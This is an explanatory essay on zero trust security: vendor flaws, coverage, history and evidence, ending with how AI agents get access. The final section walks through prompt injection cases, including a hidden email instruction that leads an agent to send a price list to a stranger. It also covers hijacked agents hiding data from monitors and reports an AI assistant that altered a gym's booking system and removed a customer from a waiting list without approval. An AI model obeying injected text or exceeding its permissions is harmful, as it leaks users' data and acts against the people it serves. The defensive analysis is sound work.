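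The researchers found ways to bypass authentication in all three, according to a Network World report republished by CISO2CISO. Zscaler's login server did not properly verify the digital signatures on statements of a user's identity, so an attacker could forge them. Netskope's product had weaknesses in how it separated customers, and Check Point's contained fixed encryption keys that exposed customer data. The Zscaler flaw resembles Microsoft's in that a service accepted a claim of identity it should have rejected, but with Zscaler the attacker didn't need to steal a key.

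At first, there was no sign that anyone had exploited the Zscaler flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54982* (2025), a public record of the vulnerability, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". WA SOC's *Zscaler Critical Vulnerability* (2025), from the Western Australian government's security center, rates the flaw critical but states that the center had received no reports of exploitation on the government's networks. Both date from August 2025, and attackers sometimes exploit a flaw only after its disclosure.

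Zscaler fixed its flaw the day AmberWolf reported it, although the problem briefly returned several days later, according to Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?*. Netskope published an advisory, but Check Point had issued neither a fix nor an advisory when FortiGuard's *Multiple ZTNA Products Authentication Bypass* appeared. FortiGuard belongs to Fortinet, which competes with all three vendors, so its prediction that attacks were highly probable deserves some caution.

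Forrester, which sells advice about zero trust, called the phrase "total bust" in the talk's title overblown. Its analysts argued that defective steel does not discredit the design of skyscrapers, and that several layers of control should keep one failure from becoming a catastrophe. They also noted that a cloud vendor can fix its product for every customer at once, while a flaw in equipment on customers' premises may require hundreds or thousands of separate fixes.

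This is a fair defense of the architecture, but Forrester also conceded that the flaws reveal "lingering implicit trust" in the systems that enforce policy. Companies that had stopped trusting their networks were now trusting a vendor's login code. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule doesn't cover the quality of that code. The reference monitor's other requirements do, but a commercial cloud platform is unlikely to be small enough for anyone to verify, so customers usually have to take the vendor's word for it.

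Products also differ in how much they check. *Evaluating Zero Trust Network Access*, a white paper from the SANS Technology Institute, tested five leading products against criteria drawn from NIST's architecture and CISA's zero trust maturity model. It concluded that many such products fall short of proper zero trust despite bold marketing.

### How much of an organization is covered?

The best-known figures come from a late 2023 Gartner survey of 303 security leaders whose organizations had adopted a zero trust strategy or planned to. Gartner (2024) reported that 63% of organizations worldwide had fully or partly implemented such a strategy, and that for most of them it covered half or less of their environment. If adopters had covered half on average and everyone else nothing, average coverage across all organizations would have been about 32%. Zero trust has probably spread since then,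 so these figures describe 2023 better than 2026.

They are also estimates by the people responsible for the work, collected by a firm that sells them advice. There is no standard way to measure how much of an organization's environment is covered, so one leader might count applications while another counts employees or devices. A leader could count the payroll application as fully covered because it has a proxy in front of it, even if nothing checks who reads which payslip.

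According to Gartner's *Top 3 Recommendations From the 2024 State of Zero-Trust Adoption Survey* (2024), the typical strategy covered up to half of the organization's environment but mitigated a quarter or less of its overall risk. This gap may exist partly because some risks, such as an honest employee's mistake, have little to do with access checks. The order in which companies convert their systems may also matter. Rose and colleagues suggest starting with a low-risk business process, so that a failure does little harm, and they consider cloud services and remote work good candidates. This is sensible, but it tends to leave old and critical systems until last.

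### What partial coverage still achieves

Defenders of zero trust reply that a network can be much safer than an open one without complete coverage, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose an office network has 100 servers, and each accepts connections from all the others. An intruder then has 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible moves from one server to another. The table shows how many of these moves remain open if the company adds gateways that refuse the intruder.

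| Arrangement | Open moves | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| No gateways | 9,900 | 100% |
| A gateway in front of each of 50 servers | 4,950 | 50% |
| Five enclaves of 20 servers, with a gateway at each boundary | 1,900 | 19% |

In the last arrangement, every server still accepts unchecked connections from 19 neighbors, so none passes the coverage test. Yet the company has closed about four-fifths of the routes for lateral movement with only five gateways. A network can fall well short of complete mediation and still make an intruder's work much harder.

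Rose and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that zero trust "prevents" compromised accounts from moving laterally. They acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials can still reach whatever the account is allowed to use, and some accounts are allowed to use a great deal. The arithmetic also treats all servers as equally valuable and all moves as equally useful, but an intruder will look for open routes and valuable servers. An intruder who takes over the payroll application doesn't need to move anywhere else, because the company has already authorized its connection to all 2,000 records.

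## Is zero trust a new design or a new name for older practice?

Companies had gateways, login tokens and access lists long before anyone spoke of zero trust, so skeptics suspect that the industry has given old practices a new name. Some of their best evidence comes from NIST's own document, in which Rose and colleagues write that the concept existed before the term, that many organizations already have parts of a zero trust architecture, and that agencies should view it as an evolution of current strategies. They wrote partly to reassure federal agencies that zero trust didn't conflict with existing security policy, but they also list five government programs that already aimed to restrict data to authorized parties, and they say that any agency that manages identities well and monitors its devices is already moving toward zero trust.

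### The case that only the name is new

In 2010, Kindervag set out three concepts: secure access to every resource, least privilege, and inspection of all traffic. Bush and Mashatan, in *ACM Queue* (2022), object that "none of these ideas is particularly novel" and that most IT professionals would call them good hygiene. They also report that some people regard zero trust as a way to market existing best practice. Saltzer and Schroeder had listed least privilege as a principle in 1975. An article in The Register (2022) links that principle to zero trust and notes a growing "backlash" against the term.

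The idea of a hostile internal network is nearly as old. Engineers at MIT designed Kerberos in the 1980s to let people prove their identity over a network that anyone might be tapping or altering. It does not treat a machine's network address as evidence of who is using it. When an employee wants a file from a server, Kerberos works roughly like this:

1. She logs in, and a central service sends her workstation a ticket that is useless to anyone who doesn't know her password.
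2. Her workstation uses this ticket to request a second one for the file server. The central service encrypts the second ticket with a key that it shares only with that server.
3. Her workstation presents the second ticket, along with a freshly timestamped message proving that the ticket is hers.
4. The server decrypts the ticket, reads her name and the expiry time, and decides for itself whether she may have the file.

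This does well on the source test and leaves authorization to each server. It is weaker on freshness, because a ticket typically lasts for hours and the server does not check with the central service whether her account is still active.

NIST also borrowed the idea of separating the component that decides whether to allow access from the one that enforces the decision. In a footnote, Rose and colleagues credit part of this idea to version 2.0 of XACML, a standard language for access rules that the industry consortium OASIS approved in 2005. In XACML, the enforcement point sends a request to the decision point, which checks it against the rules and returns an answer. A rule can refer to the user, the resource, the action and circumstances such as the time. For example, it might let clerks read personnel records between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. NIST's fourth tenet, on policies that respond to circumstances,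 was therefore also partly familiar.

Vendors have given skeptics more to criticize. By June 2023 almost every major security company had a product or service with "zero trust" in its name, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Even Forrester, where Kindervag coined the term, concedes its "overuse in marketing". In *Zero Trust Technology Integration Issues*, a collection of papers for the US Defense Department, Foltz and Simpson (2021) warn that adding a zero trust component to an old architecture doesn't make the whole architecture zero trust. Char Sample and colleagues similarly argue that a product can at best support parts of the architecture.

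Estimates of adoption show how loosely people use the term. SiliconANGLE's article cited a Gartner estimate that under 1% of large enterprises were using zero trust. A Unisys survey from the same year found that 43% of respondents already had zero trust solutions at their companies (Aiello, *Prescriptive Zero Trust*, 2024). Gartner's own survey at the end of 2023 put the share at 63%, counting partial adoption. Different samples may explain some of this spread, but the respondents can hardly have all meant the same thing by "zero trust".

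Virgil Gligor, a computer security professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calls zero trust a "buzzword." His paper *Zero Trust in Zero Trust?* (2022) argues that users of a buzzword give it different meanings in different systems and cannot rule out inadequate alternatives. This charge is hard to answer because NIST states that zero trust is not a set of specifications anyone can comply with.

### What changed in practice

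Marketing is weak evidence that zero trust is only a new name, because vendors relabel products whenever a term sells, whether or not the design behind it is new. Foltz and Simpson even assume in their complaint that a real zero trust design exists and that the products fall short of it. They had spent more than a decade building one for the US Air Force, so their work began at about the time Kindervag published his report.

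Kerberos is stronger evidence that zero trust is a new name for older practice, but its later history supports the case that zero trust is a new design. Microsoft built Kerberos into Windows 2000, so many office networks that relied on a perimeter also had a good way to identify users inside it. Intruders still moved from machine to machine, because nothing required every application to use Kerberos, and an intruder who controlled an employee's workstation could use that employee's tickets.

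Suppose an insurance company in 2008 has 40 internal applications. Twelve accept Kerberos tickets, ten keep their own password lists, and the other 18 serve any machine with an internal address. The company then puts a proxy like Google's in front of all 40 and closes every direct route, which raises the number of applications with an access check from 22 to 40. An engineer could have built the proxy from parts available at the time and might fairly say that there is nothing new in it, but it stops a thief on the office network from freely reading the 18 applications that had no check.

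The 1975 rule of complete mediation requires a check on every access, and "every" is the difficult part. A company that adds a familiar check where there was none is therefore doing what the rule requires. Skeptics tend to treat this kind of change as mere tidying up, which might be fair for most principles but not for this one.

The company has also stopped accepting an internal address as a reason for access. The Open Group's *Zero Trust Commandments*, a 2021 guide for executives, calls zero trust's assumption that anything may fail "a fundamental shift" from assuming perfect security on internal networks. This overstates the change in expert opinion, since Cheswick warned about the soft center of such networks in 1990. The phrase describes company practice more accurately, because many companies kept building networks as if the inside were safe.

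Checking the condition of the device is only partly new. In the 2000s companies could already buy products that checked a laptop's patches before letting it join the network. BeyondCorp made the laptop's condition part of the decision about each application and reassessed it while the laptop was in use. Saltzer and Schroeder required a check of authority, but they did not say that authority should depend on whether a device's software was up to date. Considering the device's condition therefore improves the policy that the check applies, but a system could satisfy complete mediation without it.

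The table sorts the main elements in the same way.

| Element | What existed before | What zero trust added | Does the addition concern mediation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A design principle from 1975 | Network access to one application at a time | Partly, since narrower grants need more checks |
| Hostile internal network | Kerberos | An end to access based on an internal address | Yes: source and coverage |
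| Decision and enforcement points | XACML | Enforcement in front of applications that had no check | Yes: coverage |
| Device condition | Patch checks when a laptop joined the network | The laptop's condition as evidence in each application's decision | Partly: better evidence, which the 1975 rule doesn't demand |
| Segmentation | Firewalls between parts of a network | Much smaller zones, sometimes with a single resource | Yes: coverage |
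| Logging and behavior analysis | Audit logs and intrusion detection | Recent behavior as evidence in access decisions | Mostly no: it is monitoring |

Segmentation is the element of zero trust that can most easily be a new name for older practice, because a gateway around a small zone is still a perimeter. 1Password's *The history, evolution, and controversies of zero trust* argues that Kindervag never quite abandoned the network model, and that his "microperimeters" let vendors weaken the core idea. A company can buy firewalls for twenty internal zones, call the result zero trust, and continue to trust everything inside each zone. The firewalls may still be worth buying, even if the label overstates what they do.

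*The Zero-trust Paradigm* (Katsis and Bertino, 2025) comes close to settling whether zero trust is new. It describes zero trust as an application of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, including complete mediation, with two additions. The first is that a system should trust nothing without comprehensive checks, and the second is that access control should center on resources and take context into account.

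Even these additions look rather old. Complete mediation already more or less demands comprehensive checks, and the 1975 picture of protection was a wall around each object. The Multics designers had also considered rules based on context, such as time of day, but gave them up partly because of the cost. The main change since then is that such checks have become practical. Rose and colleagues make a similar point about the earlier federal programs, which enforced largely static policies at a few large "choke points" because the technology of the time allowed little else.

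Katsis and Bertino concede that zero trust may not be entirely new, but they value it for pushing organizations to apply security controls systematically. They also point out that somebody has to write all the rules, a problem that is new at least in scale. Administrators often don't know which programs need to communicate, so they write permissive rules to avoid breaking anything. A network can then check every connection and still allow far too many. It would satisfy the coverage test but not least privilege, which is a good reason to keep the two principles separate.

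### Two objections from Gligor

Gligor's main criticism of zero trust is that it is impossible to achieve, not that it is old. He defines trust as belief in a security property without evidence, so zero trust would require evidence for every such belief. For example, a laptop's main processor may be unable to inspect some of the firmware, the low-level software in the laptop's components. An outside system can test this firmware by sending it challenges, and more challenges reduce the probability of missing malicious code, but never to zero.

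This is partly an objection to the name, since under NIST's definition zero trust only has to minimize uncertainty. But it also matters in practice, because much of the evidence about a laptop's condition comes from software on the laptop. Gligor also faults zero trust for rejecting the practice of verifying a sealed component once and then using it many times. He is concerned with whether a component is sound, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's advice about remembered results, which sounds like the opposite, concerns whether a person still has authority. A manager can change a person's authority with a phone call, but firmware changes less often, and a rigorous test of it may be too slow to repeat for every request.

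Gligor's other objection is that enforcement points on the network do not cover every path between trusted zones. He describes a device with two sandboxed applications, as in one of NIST's models. Each application has its own driver, the software that operates a piece of hardware, and the two pieces of hardware share an older kind of internal connection that performs no authorization. A malicious driver in the first sandbox can have its hardware exchange data directly with the second application's hardware, which bypasses every enforcement point on the network. He concludes that shrinking the trusted zones does not by itself stop attacks between them, because NIST never defines how one zone depends on another.

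Gligor does, however, credit zero trust with better login methods, remote access to particular resources instead of a whole network, and finer segmentation. These are mostly improvements in source and coverage, and a skeptic who accepts them is no longer claiming that only the name has changed.

### The commandments of The Open Group

The Open Group has tried to define zero trust precisely enough to rule things out. Its 2021 guide set out nine commandments as "assertions that can be tested", and a draft standard, open for comment until July 2024, expanded them to 13. The draft lets organizations keep and build on their existing practices. It accepts that individual commandments may reflect current best practice but claims that zero trust comes from the full set.

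Perhaps three of The Open Group's 13 requirements directly concern access checks: validate trust explicitly, put controls on individual assets, and use least privilege. Under the first, an organization must check the strength of the user's login, the session's context and the device's integrity before granting access. It must repeat these checks continuously during the session only "if available". Like NIST, The Open Group is therefore firmer about coverage than about timing. It does better on the other two tests than one might expect, because it requires organizations to remove access that somebody no longer needs, though it sets no deadline, and to protect an asset from its creation until they decommission it.

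Most of the remaining commandments are about running a security department well, covering accountability, culture, simplicity, resilience and informed decisions. Simplicity was another of the 1975 principles, under the name "economy of mechanism". A company could follow nearly all of this advice behind an old-fashioned perimeter, so the longer list arguably strengthens the skeptics' case.

### Descent or rediscovery?

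The leading texts on zero trust give little sign that anyone knowingly revived complete mediation. The reference list in NIST's SP 800-207 includes neither Saltzer and Schroeder nor James Anderson's 1972 report, which described the reference monitor. SP 800-207 begins its history of zero trust with the Defense Department's black core and the Jericho Forum, and Bush and Mashatan begin theirs in 2004.

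The Open Group's two documents do not cite the 1975 paper either. The draft standard refers to the Jericho Forum's commandments of 2007. The 2021 guide lists the closest thing to an older ancestor, a 1993 NIST report on security requirements for multi-user operating systems, the kind of system Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind.

Some people noticed the resemblance afterward. Entrust's *Zero Trust 1975 Style* (2024) recounts that staff at the security vendor had already concluded that zero trust rested on established principles when their director of product security sent them the 1975 paper. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a newsletter article, criticizes another text for tracing zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then skipping to 2020. It starts the history with Saltzer and Schroeder instead, but like The Register, it bases the connection on least privilege and passes over complete mediation,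 which zero trust resembles more closely. Katsis and Bertino do name complete mediation, though they also attribute defense in depth to the 1975 paper, which does not include it among its eight principles.

A missing citation is weak evidence on its own. By 2010 the old principles were in textbooks and courses, so an engineer could learn them without reading the paper. The ideas may also have reached SP 800-207 through other NIST guides it cites, on access control and secure engineering.

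What the zero trust texts left out is better evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder attached a warning about remembered decisions to their rule, and anyone working from their text would probably have kept it. Neither Kindervag's concepts nor NIST's tenets are nearly as strict about remembered decisions. One would expect this if people had reached the rule through experience of break-ins. Lateral movement had hurt them badly, so they demanded a check at every resource, but they were more relaxed about stale decisions, which had done less visible harm.

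Security staff probably rediscovered the idea of a check at every resource, but some of the tools they used to build it descend from work done in the 1970s. Saltzer, one of the two people who wrote the 1975 rule, also co-wrote the 1987 design document for Kerberos, a leading system for identifying people on a hostile network. NIST's later document on cloud services, SP 800-207A, comes close to restating the requirements for a reference monitor.

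### Does it reduce break-ins?

Even as a borrowed idea, zero trust would be worth adopting if it prevented break-ins. Rose and colleagues state that a properly implemented zero trust architecture will provide better security than a perimeter. In the same passage, they write that its effectiveness "may become apparent" with more experience, and that someone still has to develop ways to measure its success. Later research does not fully support their claim of better security.

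Much of the research on zero trust doesn't measure outcomes. *Zero Trust Architecture: A Systematic Literature Review* (2025) catalogs the fields that use zero trust, the technologies that support it and the difficulties of adopting it. A review of that kind can show that research on the subject is active, but not that zero trust makes systems harder to break into.

Aiello's dissertation, subtitled "Assessing the impact of Zero Trust on cyber attack prevention", calls the field sparsely researched and describes a substantial gap in understanding of how well zero trust works. He used a questionnaire about organizations' security controls and incidents to look for statistical associations, such as between unauthorized access and the use of software that monitors cloud settings. He also built a four-level maturity scale from the answers. The scale may help a company plan its work, but survey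 associations can't separate a control's effect from that of the budget and staff that came with it. Organizations that monitor more also detect more, so good monitoring could even be associated with more reported incidents.

Gligor reproduces figures from a study of 537 breaches that the Ponemon Institute carried out for IBM between May 2020 and March 2021. A breach cost an average of $5.04 million at organizations that had not started on zero trust, $4.38 million at those in an early stage, $3.71 million at those in the middle stage and $3.28 million at those with a mature deployment. The last figure is $1.76 million, or about 35%, lower than the first.

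The steady decline from stage to stage is encouraging, but the study found similar differences for several other measures.

| Measure or circumstance | Average saving per breach |
|---|---|
| Automated security | $3.81 million |
| More than 90% of access is local | $1.89 million |
| Zero trust | $1.76 million |
| Cloud migration | $1.66 million |
| Security analytics | $1.32 million |
| Encryption | $1.25 million |

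If these savings were independent, an organization with all six would save $11.69 million on a breach that would have cost about $5 million. That is impossible, so the figures must overlap heavily. Well-run, well-funded organizations probably adopt several of these measures at once, so the saving attributed to each measure includes some of the savings from the others. Taken at face value, the saving from local access would also mean that a company could save more by keeping its staff in the office, which fits poorly with zero trust's aim of making a person's location matter less.

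Every organization in the study had suffered a breach, so the figures don't measure how often breaches happen. If a group of companies with mature zero trust deployments had twenty breaches in a year at $3.28 million each, they would lose $65.6 million, more than the $50.4 million a similar group without zero trust would lose from ten breaches at $5.04 million each. But zero trust may instead prevent many small breaches, in which case the remaining ones would be unusually expensive and the study would understate the value of zero trust. The data are also more than five years old.

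Testimony from adopters is more recent in some cases, but weaker. Bush and Mashatan cite research in which 87% of security professionals who had adopted zero trust thought that it improved productivity. That doesn't show that it improved security, and people who have just led an expensive project may judge it leniently. Communications of the ACM quotes the founder of a translation company whose zero trust system assessed each login by 43 linguists on three continents. He mentions eight possible security threats, but without a comparison, readers can't tell how many of them the company's old system would have caught. NIST's practical guide demonstrated that the products work together, but this doesn't show how well they withstand attackers, and NIST lists employees of vendors such as Appgate and Amazon Web Services among the guide's authors.

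A government audit that checks whether an agency has installed the controls in its plan measures adoption. A red team, a group of hired attackers, measures protection more directly. To isolate the effect of zero trust, the same team would ideally attack the same network before and after the change, with the same starting access and the same amount of time. The researchers who broke into three commercial products in 2025 found flaws in enforcement points, which is little evidence of how far an intruder would get in a network where those points worked.

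Attackers will also adapt, which complicates any measurement. Rose and colleagues suggest that they may put more effort into stealing second login factors or attack business processes that a company has not yet converted. The company could then record fewer intrusions into its converted applications but as many overall as before. A convincing study would have to count break-ins across the whole organization, including systems that zero trust has not reached, such as old blood analyzers and forgotten servers.

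## Whose authority does an AI agent use when it asks for access?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A sales manager might tell one to handle a customer's renewal, and it would search her email, open last year's contract and draft a reply. Each step involves a tool call, which is a request to run a function, query data or change something in another system. The agent chooses its steps as it goes, partly based on what it has just read, whereas an ordinary program follows steps its developers decided in advance.

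This makes the source test harder to pass. When Maria's browser requested her payslip, the company only had to establish that the request came from Maria. An agent's tool call may carry out something the manager asked for, something another agent passed on, or something the agent chose to do without being asked. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, the user had not explicitly approved removing the customer, and the agent could not undo the removal.

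An AI agent's request can also originate in text it has read. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint paper by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in four other countries, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such attacks work because language models do not inherently separate trusted instructions from hostile content in their data.

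### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Suppose a sales manager has an agent that summarizes her email every morning. To save trouble, she lets it work under her own login, so it can also send email in her name and open the 8,000 files she has access to. A stranger emails her a question about an invoice. The email also contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background below the question, to find the current price list and email it to an outside address.

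1. The agent opens the message. The mail server checks that the manager may read her own mailbox and allows it.
2. The model treats the hidden sentence as an instruction, and the agent requests the price list. The file server checks that the manager may read it and allows it.
3. The agent sends the list to the stranger. The mail server checks that the manager may send email and allows it.

The stranger had no authority except to send the manager an email. The servers checked every access against her current permissions and reached the correct answer each time, so they passed the tests of coverage and freshness. But they attributed all three requests to her, so they failed the test of source. More frequent checks would not have helped, just as they would not have stopped the thieves who used Drift's tokens.

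Li and colleagues call this threat the "hijacked authorized agent" and study it on supercomputers that scientists share. A researcher who belongs to three projects typically gives her agent access to the data of all three, even if the job concerns only one. The agent also has to exchange encrypted messages with its language model, which usually runs elsewhere. A hijacked agent can hide stolen data in those messages, and the site cannot block them without disabling the agent.

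Rose and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2020. In a short passage on AI and other software that helps administer network security, they called authenticating that software "an open issue" and warned that an attacker might trick it or steal its credentials.

However, they saw a bigger risk that the software would mistake harmless actions for attacks, or attacks for normal activity, and they recommended regular retuning to reduce such errors. They proposed no remedy for an agent that an attacker has tricked. They were also writing about tools for security staff, whereas companies now also give agents to salespeople.

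### Three ways to give an agent access

The AI company Anthropic tells security chiefs in *Zero risk isn't the job* that "every action happens under some identity, and you need to know whose." A company has roughly three choices.

The simplest option is for the agent to borrow the user's credentials, as the sales manager's does. The company's servers need no changes, and the agent can't exceed the manager's permissions. But it can use all of them, including many that have nothing to do with summarizing email. The logs also list its actions under her name. According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide*, agents without distinct identities fall into an "attribution gap" where least privilege becomes impossible. Pomerium sells access control software, so it has an interest in the problem, but the manager's case supports the point.

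The company could instead give the agent its own identity. Its actions would then be logged separately from hers, and an administrator could disable it without locking her out. But if 30 managers share the agent, it may need access to every file that any of them could ask for, perhaps 100,000 in all. One manager could then use it to read another's files. The payroll application's `payroll_app` account had the same weakness.

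The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and has its own broad permissions. A malicious insider tells it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The request contains no hidden text. The insider does not belong to the IT group that may delete the logs, but the agent can delete them because the system checks only the agent's permissions.

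The third arrangement relies on delegation, which means passing some of one party's authority to another party that acts for it. The agent carries a short-lived credential that names both the manager and the agent and sets limits for one task. A server should then allow a request only if it falls within all three sets of permissions:

allowed = manager's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's limits

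The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". If the task is to summarize today's email, the credential lets the agent read today's messages but not open other files or send anything. The hidden instruction might still fool the model, but the file server would refuse the request for the price list.

| Arrangement | Files the stranger's text could reach | Name in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows the manager's login | 8,000 | The manager's |
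| The agent has its own identity and serves 30 managers | 100,000 | The agent's |
| The agent has a delegated credential for summarizing email | 0 | Both |

The middle figure depends on what the company grants. A separate agent that only summarized email could have its own identity and no access to files. The advantage of a delegated credential is that the same agent can have different permissions for different people and tasks.

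OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains how a company might issue such credentials. When someone gives an agent a task, the system creates a task token tied to that person and to the software running the agent. That software exchanges the token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. The company can therefore deny access at the exchange, before the agent reaches the resource. OpenAI also recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context window, the text the model can see, so that hostile text cannot cause the model to reveal them.

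Someone still has to decide what the task includes. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company's rules on vendors and amounts would allow the payment, but renewing the subscription means entering a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

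Summarizing email is easy to limit because it needs little access. An agent that answers customers' questions about their contracts has to read contracts and send email, the two permissions the stranger exploited. If one customer's message tells the agent to send back a rival's contract, the agent's request to read that contract fits its general task. A credential can identify the user, the agent and the task, but not the sentence that prompted the request. It would block the request only if it also named the customer whose contract the agent could read.

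### Token rules in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. A company might run one MCP server that searches files and another that sends email. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access without sharing her password.

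The June 2025 version of the MCP specification has several rules that address confused deputies. An agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. The server must not forward the agent's token to another service. For example, a file server that needs to fetch something from a storage company must get a separate token.

If the file server could forward the manager's token, the storage company would receive a request that seemed to come directly from her agent, and its logs would not mention the file server. An intruder who controlled the file server could also collect tokens from everyone who used it and try them on other servers. The rules prevent this reuse by making each token valid at only one server.

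The software must also send its token with every web request, even within a single session, so the server has something to check each time. But authorization is optional in the protocol. The June 2025 rules cover servers that agents reach over the web, while a server on the user's own computer is supposed to take its credentials from its local environment, which may mean using the user's login. In the manager's case, the stranger's instruction would have produced requests with valid tokens for the right servers. The protocol's rules prevent one program from misusing another's token, but a server that follows them still can't detect when an agent is using its own token for a stranger.

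### Delegation through several agents

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, sometimes one it created. Suppose the sales manager asks a planning agent for a report on her customers. The planning agent assigns one customer to a research agent, which asks a chart agent to draw that customer's orders. Each agent should receive no more authority than its part of the work requires, and never more than the agent that delegated to it has.

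| Who holds the authority | Task | Files readable if authority narrows | Files readable if everyone shares the manager's login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manager | | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Planning agent | Report on all her customers | 200 | 8,000 |
| Research agent | Summarize one customer | 12 | 8,000 |
| Chart agent | Draw one customer's orders | 1 | 8,000 |

Agents cannot be relied on to narrow the permissions they pass on, because any of them may be following a stranger's instructions. The service that issues credentials has to compare each new grant with the one it came from and refuse anything broader. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They would let agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants. An investigator could use that record to trace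 the chart agent's request back to the manager.

Narrowing permissions at delegation does not protect against later changes. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) considers what should happen if an intruder takes over an agent near the top of the chain. The agents below it still have valid credentials. A server that checks only the chart agent's identity and permissions will keep accepting its requests, although the instructions behind them may now come from the intruder.

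Khan and Syed therefore separate the authority that an agent received from the part it may currently use. If D is what the planning agent's delegation gave the research agent, and E(t) is what the research agent may do at time t, the rule is:

E(t) ⊆ D

E(t) can shrink to nothing but never grow beyond D. When the system is notified of a compromise, it identifies the branches of the chain that depend on the affected agent and cuts their permissions or moves them into a restricted "jail" mode, while unrelated work continues. If the system cannot get current information about an agent in the chain, it denies the request by default. That is the safe choice, but it would make every agent's work depend on a steady supply of security reports.

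Reports have to travel both up and down the chain because text moves in both directions. The research agent may read a customer's document that contains a hidden instruction and copy that instruction into the summary it sends back. The planning agent then reads the instruction and can act on it with access to 200 files, while the research agent has access to only 12. Under Khan and Syed's model, a warning about the research agent can trigger a reassessment of the planning agent's related work.

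The model is a design presented without experiments. It assumes that another system detects the compromise, that delegation records are reliable and that every protected operation passes through an enforcement point. These are large assumptions, particularly the first, because a successful prompt injection may leave no obvious sign.

### Resources that agents acquire

Agents can also obtain authority that nobody delegated to them. An agent with permission to rent a server may also receive a password or key, which may give access to far more than the task requires. Zhu and Wang argue that permission to buy something should not automatically include permission to use what the agent receives.

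In one example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on a single computer that can only read data. The purchase passes every check on price, order and delivery, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, powers the user never meant to give the agent. A spending limit doesn't solve this, because some resources are free. An agent might open four free accounts when its user wanted one. A refund doesn't solve it either if the credential keeps working after the money comes back.

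Amazon's cloud service already partly addresses this by requiring one permission to launch a machine and another to attach a particular role to it. The role determines what the machine may do. Zhu and Wang want a rule that works across providers. Their system quarantines whatever the agent acquires, asks the provider what the resource can actually do, and compares the answer with the task's limits. The agent can use the resource only after this check, through an intermediary that keeps the real credential.

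In tests of these rules, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a more realistic trial that started software containers, the two legitimate requests went through, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start request. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, so the results show that the design works as they intended, but not that it would withstand an inventive attacker. Their proofs also assume complete mediation, meaning that every acquisition and every later use passes through the intermediary. A provider that emails a password directly to the agent would break that assumption.

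### Checking what an agent does

In computer security, attestation usually means that a machine or program proves which software it is running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents use attestation to prove that their code is unmodified. This would reveal that an intruder had replaced the agent's program, but it would not reveal a prompt injection. The sales manager's agent was running unmodified code when hostile text it had read caused it to send away the price list.

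Li and colleagues propose attesting to the agent's behavior as well. Before an agent starts work on a supercomputer, their system, AEGIS, receives a profile of what the task should involve, including which folders the agent may read, which outside addresses it may contact, which tools it may use and how much data it may send. A monitor on each machine watches the agent's requests to the operating system and reports to a central verifier. If the agent breaks its limits, the verifier can have the system slow the job, suspend it, or end it and revoke the credentials.

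The verifier also compares the actions of different agents. One hijacked agent could leave data in a shared folder for another to collect and send out, and each agent's actions might look harmless on their own. AEGIS raises an alert when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterward. Uncompromised agents that work together also do this, so a site with many of them would presumably have to list the permitted exchanges in advance.

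With the monitor reporting every second, AEGIS detected all four types of attack that Li and colleagues tried, usually in less than a second. It raised no false alarms on the legitimate work they tested. The limits alone caught only 75% of attacks, apparently because the rest stayed within what the task allowed. The system reached 100% by also looking for known injection patterns. AEGIS responds after an action has begun, so a fast agent may send some data before the system stops it.

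The profile has the same weakness as a delegated credential, because it depends on someone describing the task correctly. AEGIS can save work by having a language model infer the limits from a description of the task. But a vague description could produce loose limits, and an attacker who could influence the description might widen them.

### What the 2026 guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate published the joint paper on May 1, 2026, with CISA and the National Security Agency from the United States and partners from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organizations to fit agents into existing security practice, including NIST's zero trust architecture, instead of treating AI as a separate discipline.

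The paper comes closer to the 1975 rule on the four tests than NIST's tenets do. For coverage, the agencies want a central policy decision point to verify identity and authorization for each request. For source, they want each agent to be a separate party with its own cryptographic keys, and they want the system to deny any agent or key that is not in a trusted registry. The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision if the system evaluates permissions only at startup. They also want administrators to periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running, which helps with the life cycle test.

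The agencies do not seem to believe these controls are enough. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Many companies will probably ignore this cautious advice, since the most valuable uses of an agent tend to involve sensitive data. The agencies themselves note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense.

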